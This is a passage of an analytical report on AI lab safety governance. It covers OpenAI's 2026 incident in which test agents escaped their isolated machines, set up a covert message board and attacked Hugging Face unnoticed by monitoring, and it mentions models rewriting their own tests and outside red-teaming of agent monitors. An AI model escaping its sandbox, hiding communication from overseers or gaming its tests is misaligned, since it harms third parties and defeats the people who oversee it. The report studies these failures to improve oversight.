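OpenAI faced a case of scattered knowledge in the summer of 2026. During tests of their hacking ability, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the isolated computers they were running on and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's summary of its investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is unusually frank about who knew what.

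In late May, one internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed one weakness and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board. The hacking tests then resumed. The leaders of that response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

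The security response came more than five weeks after the first observation. Staff had noticed an important sign of trouble, so a general duty to notice had worked to that extent. The security team also succeeded in repairing the system it thought was broken, but nobody connected its response with the earlier observation.

The researchers running the tests did not connect the attack to their agents either. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert them to what the agents were doing, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it found that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some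 early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Supporters of integration can cite this as the kind of coordination failure Chen described in his memo, which would be less likely if the people who watch for strange behaviour worked alongside the people who run the tests. Critics can argue that nobody had all the information, and that moving specialists into separate teams makes this more likely to happen again. Both are right that the response lacked someone to receive the report in May, recognise that it was about more than one misbehaving agent, and still remember it when the security team opened its incident in July.

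The July merger might not have filled that gap, because it joined safety to research, and part of the failure was in a security response. If security reported to Brockman by then, as Intelligibberish relays, the merger left safety and security under different executives. OpenAI's account doesn't identify the team that saw the signs in May, so safety staff may also have seen them and told the wrong people, or model builders may have seen them and told nobody.

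Outside investigators can't settle this because OpenAI limited their task. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, which is a great deal of evidence about the models, but the failure to pass on the warning happened in May and June. The public has only OpenAI's account of that failure, and the company said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

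Under either structure, it would have helped if OpenAI had kept a single list of unexplained behaviour by its models, with a named person who had to close each entry and a rule that security staff check the list before restarting a test. A focal point with one day a week could maintain such a list. She would need to know who understood each entry and keep asking them about it, even if she didn't understand it herself.

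### What the timing can and can't prove

TNW noted that the reported end of Preparedness came weeks after the models escaped. OpenAI missed the signs in May, and the attack was over by mid-July, before the team is supposed to have ended, so its closure can't have caused the failure.

The same dates are evidence against the idea that a central team is enough, because Preparedness existed throughout May, June and early July and didn't prevent the incident. However, assessing what a model could do is different from watching what it does during a test, and the second job may have belonged to other people. The attack may have been the kind of event that the team existed to anticipate, as TNW thinks, but even if a team anticipates a danger in a written assessment, somebody still needs to be on duty when it appears.

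OpenAI still held models back after the team had reportedly gone. It delayed training runs after the attack, slowed work on its next model in August and halted another release in September. These decisions support Chen's argument, because they show that the company could still act on danger signs under the new structure. But they came just after the most embarrassing incident in its history, when any chief executive would have listened to safety staff. An organisation's behaviour in the months after an accident is a poor guide to its behaviour two years later, as NASA showed between the Challenger and Columbia disasters.

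The September case best supports integration, because researchers inside the company raised the concerns and someone with authority acted on them. But the following month OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accuse the company of putting corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI cites a "breach of trust".

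TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. That would mainly test how open the company is, and an open company can still ignore its safety staff. A better test would compare how long warnings took to reach a decision maker before and after July 2026. Only OpenAI has those records. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that outside assessors from four organisations signed agreements with the company in November. These assessors may be able to ask for some of the records.

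### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers and engineers apply Microsoft's published AI principles to particular products. It had about 30 people at its largest, but a reorganisation the previous autumn had already reduced it to about seven.

Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. That May, the office's head, Natasha Crampton, wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, about a third of them full time. By that count, the team Microsoft cut was a small part of the whole. Former members told journalists that product staff often could not see how the principles applied to their own designs, and that the team had existed to show them. Neither a rule-writing office nor a part-time champion can easily do that job. In terms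 of the table comparing five arrangements, Microsoft kept its central unit and its focal points but removed the specialists who worked closest to the products.

Meta, by contrast, broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into the group building generative AI products. Others went to AI infrastructure teams. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. This was much like the integration Chen later described, with specialists working inside the teams whose work they had been reviewing.

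Meta may have lost less leverage than OpenAI's critics would expect, since its separate team reportedly had little. The team had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could carry out its proposals. If a central unit can't persuade other departments to act, its members might do better working inside those departments, where they can at least change a training set or a test themselves.

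After a lab dissolves or merges its safety team, it can be hard to find out whether the former members still have time for safety work. Suppose a company moves 30 full-time safety specialists into product teams and, within a year, their new managers have given each of them launch tasks for half the week. The company can truthfully say that it dismissed nobody and that all 30 still work on safety, even though it has lost the equivalent of 15 full-time safety posts. It could detect this loss by asking the 30 how they spent the previous month, and asking again the week before a launch.

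## What do people who hold these jobs in AI companies report?

In studies published between 2019 and 2023, before the frontier labs took their present form, academic researchers asked people in technology companies how they do this kind of work and what gets in the way. Most interviewees worked on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", which includes fairness, privacy and accountability. A fairness specialist might find that a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another. That danger differs from a model that can break into computers, but her position is much like a safety specialist's, because she also has to persuade a product team to change something it is about to release.

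For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, including engineers, lawyers and product managers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Their study built on a 2019 analysis by Metcalf, Moss and boyd, who argued that three beliefs common in technology companies conflict with the work of staff they called "ethics owners": that technology can solve most problems, that talent rises on merit, and that markets should decide.

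Company secrecy limited what these researchers could learn. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and at most one in six gave an interview. Many who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four who accepted declined to be recorded. Both teams also found some participants by asking for recommendations, and people tend to recommend those they know and agree with. The interviews are therefore evidence of how things can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

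### Agreement without authority

Ali and colleagues' interviewees mostly described engineers and product managers as agreeable. One said that everyone she approached wanted to help. Difficulties arose when a recommendation required time or money, because the product manager controlled both. A former engineer said that no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Another interviewee met no hostility, but colleagues said they had to "get to launch". The forty engineers who sincerely agree that safety is part of their job, but still leave the nine runs unexamined, resemble the colleagues these interviewees described.

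People without authority had to rely on persuasion. "Dave" (Ali and colleagues changed the names) worked in trust and safety. Before presenting a result, he found out who had the most influence on the product team and made sure that person would be in the room. "Ayesha", a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, had to remind engineers about her requests, but not so often that she annoyed them.

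Some people are very good at this, but it makes the outcome depend on who is involved. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff put more effort into teams that cared about the work, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or irritated. That is a sensible use of one person's limited time, but it could leave the least careful teams with the least scrutiny.

One manager's account shows how easily a team could avoid scrutiny. "Siva", a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and problems rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias. Siva was right that a small central team can't audit every product, but without asking for a second opinion, he had little chance of learning whether his teams' standards were good enough.

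Other product staff instead tried to hand all the ethics work to the specialists, even though the staff knew the model better. This resembles what Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suspected had happened at banks with chief risk officers. The interviews don't show whether these staff were more careful before the specialists arrived.

Much of the work consisted of helping departments understand one another. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), which drew on interviews and workshops with people in a range of roles and companies, calls this "bridging" and found that it was important but under-recognised. At a lab, it might mean explaining to a lawyer why nine unusual runs matter, and to the engineers what evidence the lawyer needs. If it goes well, the departments cooperate, and there may be little evidence of the work that made this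 possible.

### What the company counts

Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees talked about "North Star" metrics, the main figures that a company's teams work towards, such as revenue or monthly users. Dave said quarterly goals got in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Early in his career, someone told him that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make one of the North Star metrics about ethics.

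"James" was an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a product alone than by deliberately slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia had asked for the same kind of proof about the foam.

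Employers often responded by asking ethics staff to invent their own measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this could help. But Ali and colleagues point out that it takes time away from practices that would probably do some good, and that the goal may not be measurable. When one specialist recommended a fairness tool, engineers asked him whether they had to score 80 per cent, or 85, and he often had no clear answer. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. For example, if a lab rewarded teams for the share of odd results they closed, the quickest way to do well would be to close them without investigating.

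People who did this work alongside another job had particular trouble getting credit for it. Of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 11 volunteered time outside their official roles, and 14 worked on their projects alone. One interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. Another described raising a concern and then facing the question "Whose job is this?"

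At several companies, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models due for release, sometimes at risk to their own careers. This is good evidence that ordinary staff can notice problems nobody has assigned to them, but much weaker evidence that a company can rely on them to do so. Rakova and colleagues looked for people who were already doing the work, so they could not count those who noticed a problem and decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

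Reorganisations then undid some of what people had achieved. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. A change of manager hurts specialists who work by persuasion more than other staff, because their influence depends on relationships with particular people. Such relationships may be part of what OpenAI lost each time it dissolved a safety team. A written right to see test results before a launch would still apply after a reorganisation.

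Dave left the company where he had started the ethics work. He feared that a serious problem would surface just before or after a launch, and that he would have to blow the whistle without protection. He also said that people in his position were often not senior enough to make such decisions. Many participants thought the pressure was greater for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described stress, and several left their organisations within a year of the interviews.

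### What helped

Early involvement was the clearest help. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when product teams consulted them during design. If a team came to them after training a model, any large change meant a scramble before launch. "Gabriel", who had a background in philosophy, thought early contact would remove most of the resentment and wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. Several interviewees wanted senior managers to make early review compulsory instead of leaving it up to product teams.

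Some specialists presented their concerns as matters of product quality. "Kate", who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This argument would probably work for the nine runs, since customers don't want a coding tool that rewrites their tests. It would be less useful against a model with dangerous hacking skills, because some customers might pay for those skills. A specialist who has always argued from quality may then find that she has taught her colleagues to ignore any other reason.

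The study of cross-functional work found that people also "piggybacked" on existing initiatives, and some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees similarly used existing communication channels. One circulated screenshots of a model's bad results to build support. A few organisations went further and set up reviews that several teams shared, sometimes with support from the legal department. Most interviewees with official roles said they benefited from being free to shape their own jobs. That freedom is useful in a new field, but it can leave people unsure what their employer allows.

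Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how an imaginary AI company might do better. The workshop's recommendations included veto power at several levels of the organisation. The participants had chosen to attend an event about responsible AI, and some came from universities, government and campaign groups, so their support for a veto is not surprising. None of the companies in the study had tested whether a veto led to better decisions.

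Frontier labs have since written safety frameworks that give some specialists a formal role in release decisions, so the complaint that nobody had built ethics into the process may be out of date. But the complaint about launches came up again in 2026.

### Twelve launches and a resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 frontier model launches. That is an average of at least one report every three and a half months.

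Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He mainly criticized what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because some faults appear only when people use a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports Robinson's objection that the stakes of the inevitable failures grow as models become more capable. The disagreement is partly about whether the company will still be able to repair the next mistake.

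Robinson did not blame his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. If he is right, a lab full of conscientious people can still be careless as a whole, which would count against relying on a general duty alone. It would not much help the case for specialists either, since Robinson was himself an experienced specialist who had helped write the company's rules. He felt that he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but that the pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

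Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes two proposals from Robinson. He said AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, including nuclear power and aviation. He also said that before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Days earlier, it had halted a release after its own researchers raised concerns. This is consistent with Robinson's view, because a company that stops when it finds a danger can still be moving too fast to find others.

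People at other labs have also described pressure of this kind. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his letter, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." He did not give a specific reason for leaving, so his letter is weak evidence of how Anthropic organises safety. That same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026). She feared that the company would break its promises about advertising because it needed revenue. Her complaint is very different from a concern about losing control of a model, though news reports often group such departures together.

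People who resign in public are also not a fair sample of safety staff. Suppose that one in five safety employees at a lab thinks managers ignore warnings, and that those employees are ten times as likely as their colleagues to speak to the public. The share of critics among the people we hear from would be:

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71 per cent

Newspaper readers would then think that most of the staff were unhappy, when four-fifths were not. There is also a bias in the other direction, because staff who still work at a lab may keep quiet if they have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs, as many of the people Ali and colleagues approached did. Nobody can tell from public accounts which bias is larger. An anonymous survey of all of a lab's safety staff would be far more informative.

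### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the time Robinson resigned. Two of them had to talk to people outside the company as part of their jobs, and the dispute is largely about how they did it.

All three wanted people to remain able to read a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Staff can check it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't, and it is the source of much of what is known about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported that these checks had become substantially harder than with earlier models. One cause may be a new design that passes information through some of the model's layers more than once before the model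 writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared the general worry but said the company had not gone far in that direction.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about the new design. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

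People who hold these jobs have given their views in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and in posts and interviews. The table lists what each of them says.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still developing its rules for the investigation |
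| Balesni | Seeking an agreement between labs to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He understood that senior staff supported the work, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Joint leader of a programme on safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

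OpenAI disputes this account. It says an investigation found that the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Its research leaders said the company encouraged internal discussion of safety. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail account itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

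The public statements don't establish why the company dismissed the researchers. Understanding AI notes that a company that had dismissed people for dissent would have every reason not to admit it, but a company that had dismissed them for good reasons would deny it too. The researchers' denials are also inconclusive, since people would deny a leak whether or not they were responsible for it. The text of the rules as they stood in August and a record of what managers had approved would be better evidence. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

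In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and not to make models harder to monitor while it still relied on monitoring for safety. They also asked it to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns openly, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They mention that 394 employees signed a petition on "pacing" AI development, a term they credit to Wang. Some current employees therefore share the concern about speed raised by people who have left, although signing a petition takes less commitment than resigning.

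### A job with an unclear limit

Korbak had to win METR's trust while protecting OpenAI's secrets, and doing more of one could make the other harder. He and his superiors also disagreed about how much outsiders should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from them, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Such disagreements are normal when a company appoints someone to deal with outside investigators, but they become dangerous for that person if nobody has written down the limits on outsiders' access.

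The two sides interpret the use of disappearing messages differently. Korbak calls it a "basic security best practice", since a message that no longer exists can't be stolen. He and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited those messages as a reason for dismissing the pair. An investigator might be suspicious of messages that nobody can check. With a list of approved apps, staff would have known in advance which view the company took. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. If so, staff either misunderstood them or didn't follow them.

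Whoever is right, the case could affect colleagues who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the engineer with the nine odd runs wants to ask a contact at an outside safety organisation whether other models have rewritten their own tests. Asking is worth about a day's pay to her, while losing her job would cost her a year's pay, or about 230 working days. She will stay silent if she thinks the chance of dismissal is above 1 in 230, or about 0.4 per cent. OpenAI says it is very forgiving of honest mistakes, but even at a forgiving company, most of these conversations wouldn't happen if staff couldn't rule out such a small risk.

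Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but it is what one would expect from the calculation. A lab could check by comparing how many questions its staff sent to outside safety organisations in the months before and after the dismissals.

Clear rules would reduce the fear, but a clear rule can still be a bad one, such as a ban on all contact with outsiders. Hindustan Times describes a more useful example from Anthropic, which told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the designs of its models. Under a rule like that, the engineer could send her nine runs and leave out how the model works. If the runs revealed something about the design, she would need a named person who could give her a written answer before Wednesday.

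## What do laws, codes and public pledges require labs to appoint?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer, and it sets out the resources, access and protection the officer must have. Most of the AI safety rules that governments and companies have drawn up since 2024 leave such details to the lab.

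### The data protection officer

Article 37 of the GDPR requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. The same rule applies to companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive information, such as health records. The officer must be an expert in data protection law and practice, and can be an employee or an outside contractor.

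Article 38 of the GDPR addresses most of the ways focal points fail. The organisation must give the data protection officer the resources they need and involve them "properly and in a timely manner" in every data protection issue. NASA did not involve its safety staff in this way on the night before Challenger's launch. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to carry out their tasks, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests.

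The officer's tasks under Article 39 include advising staff, monitoring compliance and dealing with the regulator, but not blocking projects. Managers can reject the officer's advice, much as an airline's accountable executive can overrule a safety manager, though regulators' guidance recommends that they record their reasons. But a data protection authority can order a company to stop using people's data. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules on the officer's position up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

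The law doesn't specify how much time an officer needs. The guidance calls it good practice to set a percentage for anyone who does the job part time, but doesn't give a figure. The UN, by contrast, sets a minimum of 20 per cent for gender focal points.

EU data protection law limits which other jobs a data protection officer can hold. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of X-FAB Dresden, whose data protection officer also chaired its works council. The court held that a conflict of interest exists if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. If AI safety had the same rule, a chief science officer who helps to choose which models a lab trains could hardly also serve as its safety officer, as Anthropic's does.

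The protection against dismissal is limited because an employer can always give another reason. The real reason can then be hard to establish, as it was in OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers. Germany goes further than the GDPR by letting many employers dismiss a data protection officer only for a serious cause.

In 2023, about 25 European authorities asked organisations and their data protection officers how the role worked in practice, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinated the survey, published the findings in January 2024. Most officers reported that they had the necessary skills and that nobody told them how to do their job. But the regulators also found officers who lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. Some organisations that were required to appoint an officer had not done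 so.

Five years after the GDPR took effect, some data protection officers still lacked the resources that the law required organisations to give them. The survey is less useful for judging how common each problem was, because the authorities chose their own samples and relied heavily on what organisations and officers reported about themselves.

### What the rules for AI ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risks, those large enough to affect society as a whole. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign and follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

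That chapter commits companies to "defining clear responsibilities" for these risks at every level and to giving the people responsible "appropriate resources", including money, staff, information and computing power, but it sets no amounts. It also describes a structure that regulators will presume to be good enough. In that structure, a board committee oversees the work, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product development. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the system works.

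The suggested structure combines a general duty for line managers with an independent specialist. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety could not fill the monitoring role because she is also responsible for research. The company could still comply by giving the role to another executive or by showing that a different structure suits it.

The earlier Seoul commitments require less. Sixteen companies made these voluntary promises at a summit in May 2024, including a promise to keep reviewing their internal governance, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out the rest. Each company decides what is sufficient, so one that gave a single junior employee two hours a week could claim to have kept this promise. The text names nobody who could overrule that claim.

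California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is binding but also lets companies choose how to assign responsibility for safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check their claims. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure staff follow the framework. A central team, a network of focal points or a general staff duty could each meet that requirement.

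The law is stronger once a company has published its framework, because the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow that framework. A lab whose framework promised every focal point eight protected hours a week would take a legal risk each time a manager took those hours back. This may discourage labs from making such specific promises, since vague ones are much harder to break.

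SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. That would clearly include a focal point, but it is less clear whether it includes the engineer with the nine runs. If her company has told everyone that safety is their job, she could argue that she is covered, but her employer could reply that her job is building models. Other laws may protect her, but she would be safer under this one if she had a written safety role.

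The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Lawmakers later agreed to bring the act closer to California's SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Ziosi describes New York's act and Illinois's law, SB 315, as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

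| Text | Legal force | Who must have the job? | Time and resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | A data protection officer, in organisations that meet the conditions | Whatever the tasks require | No instructions, no conflicting duties, no dismissal for doing the job |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Named executives and a board committee, in the suggested structure | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power | The executive who monitors risk should not run research or products |
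| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | The company decides | "Sufficient resources" | No specific rule |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The company decides and publishes its practices | The company decides | Legal protection for risk staff who report dangers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A board committee and an external auditor | No reported minimum | An outsider assesses the controls |

None of these texts gives a safety specialist inside the company the right to stop a release.

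### Assessors who work inside the lab

Outsiders have tested AI models for years, but usually only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

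In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had the final say over which findings from the evaluators who tested its models appeared in the safety documents it published with them. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

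In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

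Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that staff are free to treat METR's team much like colleagues who work on alignment. The engineer could therefore take her nine runs to them herself.

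Only METR has terms this generous. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They examine different things.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
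|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides are still discussing a second study |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; a longer study planned for early 2027 |
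| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI has kept more control than Anthropic. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. It may ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though these are the models outsiders are least able to check in other ways. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

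OpenAI also restricts Apollo's conversations with staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. These limits might not reassure an OpenAI engineer who has seen nine odd runs and has a hostile manager.

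Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what approved staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

### Promise and practice

Critics mainly object that OpenAI did not deliver what it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots." Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw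 quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't have the final say over much of what investigators examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises also appear in the assessors' own announcements.

By December, one of the assessors, Apollo, was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering only "one part of one model's training." If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the question it set out to study. Apollo was free to complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, whereas an employee who criticised the same restrictions in the press could lose her job.

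OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also said assessors get some of the same access as its own researchers, including to source code, training data and monitoring systems.

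Labs have reason to be cautious, because an assessor with full access could leak information or be hacked. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed that nobody had reached sensitive information. These risks are a good reason to make assessors work on the company's own computers, as Anthropic does, but a weaker one for choosing which employees they may talk to.

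In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if a report would show criminals how to get round a safeguard. But a report that criticises how managers handled a warning gives criminals nothing to exploit, so delaying it would mostly spare the company embarrassment.

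### Which failures can outsiders repair?

Outside assessors are best placed to help with career pressure, because a launch manager doesn't write their performance reviews or decide their promotions. They can also get a warning past managers who don't want to pass it on. For example, the safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. NASA's Jesse Moore had no comparable source before Challenger's launch.

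Outsiders can also find things that insiders have missed. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI after a three-week test with a colleague from Redwood Research. These tests show that a short visit can be worthwhile, but not that outsiders are better than a lab's own specialists, who may have found other weaknesses without publishing them.

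Assessors with access to several teams' records might also have connected the separate warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. But each of OpenAI's pilots is limited to an agreed subject, so the assessors' knowledge could be as scattered as the teams'.

A shortage of time is harder to fix from outside. Six assessors who each work 40 hours a week have 240 hours between them. If they are half as fast as an insider, an investigation like the one into the nine runs would take 48 of those hours, and five such investigations would fill the team's week. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab." His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in saying that more checks are needed, but the hours calculated above support his claim.

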